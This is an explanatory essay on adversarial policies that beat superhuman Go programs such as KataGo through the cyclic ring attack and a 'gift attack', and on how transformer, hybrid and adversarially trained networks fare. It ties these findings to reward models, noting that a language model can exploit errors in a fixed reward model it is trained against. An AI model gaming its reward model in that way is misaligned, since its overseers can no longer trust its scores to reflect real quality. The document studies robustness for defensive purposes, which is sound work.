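In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest open-source program when these experiments took place, learns by playing against itself. Its neural network has two main outputs. One suggests moves, and the other, the value head, estimates the probability of winning from the current position. Before each move, the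 program searches possible continuations, and the number of visits is roughly how many positions it examines.

Like a reward model, KataGo's value head is a learned network that scores situations, including many unlike those in its training data. An adversary trained to beat a fixed copy of KataGo can gain from any errors in the network, just as a language model can gain from errors in a fixed reward model it is trained against.

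KataGo also differs from reward models in important ways. Its search can correct a mistake by the value head, while an ordinary reward model gives its score after a single pass. KataGo learns from the results of its own games instead of from human preferences, and the rules determine exactly who won, so we can tell when its estimate was wrong without a stand-in for human judgement. The adversary can change the position only by making legal moves, and KataGo can respond to each one. Most of these differences favour the defender. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, chose Go partly because they expected robustness to be easier to achieve there than in most other domains.

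### The cyclic attack

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary that played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to help predict its replies, but could not access the network's weights. The first adversary beat KataGo only when KataGo used little or no search, by getting it to pass too early. After the researchers blocked this strategy with a fixed rule, a second adversary found the cyclic attack.

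In this attack, KataGo surrounds a small group of the adversary's stones with a ring of its own stones, and the adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, which even an amateur would see. But KataGo treats the ring as safe and typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the adversary captures the ring.

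The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Its training used 10% to 14% as much computation as KataGo's, depending on the estimate. Yet it loses to human amateurs, so it must win by exploiting a specific error in KataGo's play rather than by playing well. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then exploited the same error to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

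### A local rule for life and death

Without retraining, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People have used cyclic attacks to beat several more. The open-source programs all use convolutional networks, and the closed-source ones probably do too. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that a convolutional network learns a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe from capture, and that this rule fails on larger groups.

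One such rule might estimate a group's liberties, which are the empty points next to it. A group with many liberties is hard to capture. The network could keep a running total of liberties as it moves from stone to stone. This count would stop at the end of a line of stones, but on a ring it would return to its starting point and might include the same liberties again, so a ring with few liberties could look safe. This rule is hypothetical, but there is some evidence that KataGo processes rings in a distinctive way. Wang and colleagues changed one stone to break a ring and compared the network's internal activations before and after. The activations differed little in layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 changed strongly.

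*Beyond the Board*, a post by the research institute FAR.AI, suggests that convolutional networks may struggle with rings larger than their local visual field. This can't be literally true of the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked. It had 40 blocks, and if each had two layers of the usual 3-by-3 filters, its final receptive fields were 161 points wide, over eight times the width of the board. If locality is to blame, it must be because it leads the network to learn a faulty local rule in training instead of a better one that it could also compute.

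### A Go program built on a transformer

Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing KataGo's convolutional layers with a 16-layer vision transformer, which uses patches of 2 by 2 points and isn't restricted to local processing. They trained it only on self-play games from it and its smaller predecessors, so it couldn't copy mistakes from a convolutional program. Training took an estimated 563 V100 GPU-days, assuming efficient settings. The researchers estimated that at 32,768 visits the program played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

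Fine-tuning the original cyclic adversary against the transformer for 409 GPU-days produced a version that won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against a convolutional network, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. That rate is low, but the adversary loses to amateurs, so it should win almost no games against such a strong program unless the program has a weakness similar to the convolutional network's.

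The transformer also misjudged rings on smaller boards, where distant stones are easier to relate. The fine-tuned adversary beat it on boards as small as 13 by 13. For 11-by-11 boards, the evidence is a single position that the researchers constructed by hand. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, Black was still winning, but the estimate for White fell to 1.7%. Audits of reward models look for the same kind of fault, in which the score changes although the correct judgment does not. With more search, at 2,048 visits, the transformer also judged the ring correctly and gave White only 6.5%.

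### What the transformer result rules out

Convolution isn't necessary for the weakness, because a network without convolutional layers in its main body has it too, but it could still contribute to the weakness in convolutional programs. One commenter on *Beyond the Board*, who had suspected convolution, accepted that the result counted against it but noted that the attack on the transformer looked different. The adversary tended to build small groups inside the ring and left little open space on the board. However, Tseng and colleagues also trained a 10-block convolutional network in a similar way as a control, and it too was highly vulnerable to the adversary fine-tuned against the transformer, so this version of the attack doesn't rely on a weakness found only in transformers.

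The control also allows a rough comparison of the two architectures. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as training made them stronger at ordinary Go. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that transformers may be marginally more robust at a given strength. The comparison is weak evidence in the wider dispute over the two architectures because it comes from one training run of each.

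A much deeper transformer or some other architecture might judge rings correctly. Tseng and colleagues doubt that a few more layers would be enough, because the 16-layer network already failed on small boards. The transformer kept KataGo's input features and output layers, so those also remain possible causes of the failure.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause. A program that only plays against itself may rarely meet an opponent that tries to capture a large ring. If the program wrongly rates rings as safe, neither side will try to attack one, and the games never correct the mistake.

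### A hybrid that lost less often

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two architectures in a network of seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks, interleaved to alternate between local and global processing. They compared the hybrid with a network of ten convolutional blocks trained on the same million games between strong human players.

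The researchers then had both networks play the original cyclic adversary from 24 openings that already contained a ring, with 30 games from each. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70.44% of games and the hybrid in 23.91%. Both networks had the same training data and number of blocks, so the result is good evidence that architecture can affect how well a network handles rings.

The hybrid was still far from reliable. Ju and colleagues also had the networks predict who would own each point at the end of the game, from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error on the rings was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. A confident wrong prediction has a squared error of 4, and a prediction of 0, which favours neither side, has an error of 1. If the figures are averages over the stones in the rings, as their size suggests, the hybrid did slightly worse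 than always predicting 0 would have.

The experiment also shows that a network can misjudge rings without learning from self-play. Neither network had learned from self-play, yet the convolutional one lost most of its games. Human games and self-play games may both contain too few large rings to correct a faulty rule.

### Old and new adversaries

If the only cause were a lack of examples, adding positions with rings to the training data should solve the problem. KataGo's developer began doing this in December 2022, starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions based on the cyclic attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive method on an older KataGo network. They trained it against the latest adversary, trained a new adversary against the improved network, and repeated this for nine rounds.

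The table gives the adversaries' win rates and the number of visits the defending program used. More visits make a program harder to beat.

| Defending program | Older adversary | Newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds | about 3% at 300 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits |
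| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

If the researchers had tested only the older adversaries, all four programs would have looked almost completely robust. The new adversaries in the table still used cyclic attacks, but changed the size or shape of the ring and the group inside it. A person who knows how to stop one version can stop the others, but the networks had apparently learned to recognise particular kinds of ring instead of the general danger. A lack of examples therefore can't fully explain the networks' weakness.

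Training on rings also left KataGo open to a different attack. Against the December 2023 version, one adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. A rule against repeating earlier positions then prevented KataGo from making the recapture it needed. After the developer added examples of this "gift attack" to the training data, that adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 version. But a new cyclic adversary, trained for only 293 more GPU-days, won 75% of games against the same version.

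Adversarial training did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against the network from the nine-round experiment, starting from an early version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. The new adversary was trained with about 5% of the computation used to train the defending network. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

The nine-round experiment also shows why covering every variation takes so much compute. Training the defending network against known attacks took 282 GPU-days in total, while training adversaries to find new ones took 5,114.

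Ju and colleagues tested their hybrid only against the original adversary, so its 23.91% loss rate should be compared with the table's middle column. An adversary trained against the hybrid might win much more often. The repaired reward models might also fail more often against an adversary trained to exploit them, because researchers tested them mainly on edits chosen in advance.

### Transformers in KataGo itself

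By August 2026, KataGo had released its own transformer-based network. The Go analysis service AI Sensei reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that switching to this network made its analysis significantly stronger at essentially the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. AI Sensei sells this analysis, and its report concerns ordinary games. No one appears to have published a test of the new network against an adversary trained to beat it. The network's greater strength is weak evidence that it is robust, since both networks that Tseng and colleagues trained became easier for the original adversary to beat as they got stronger.
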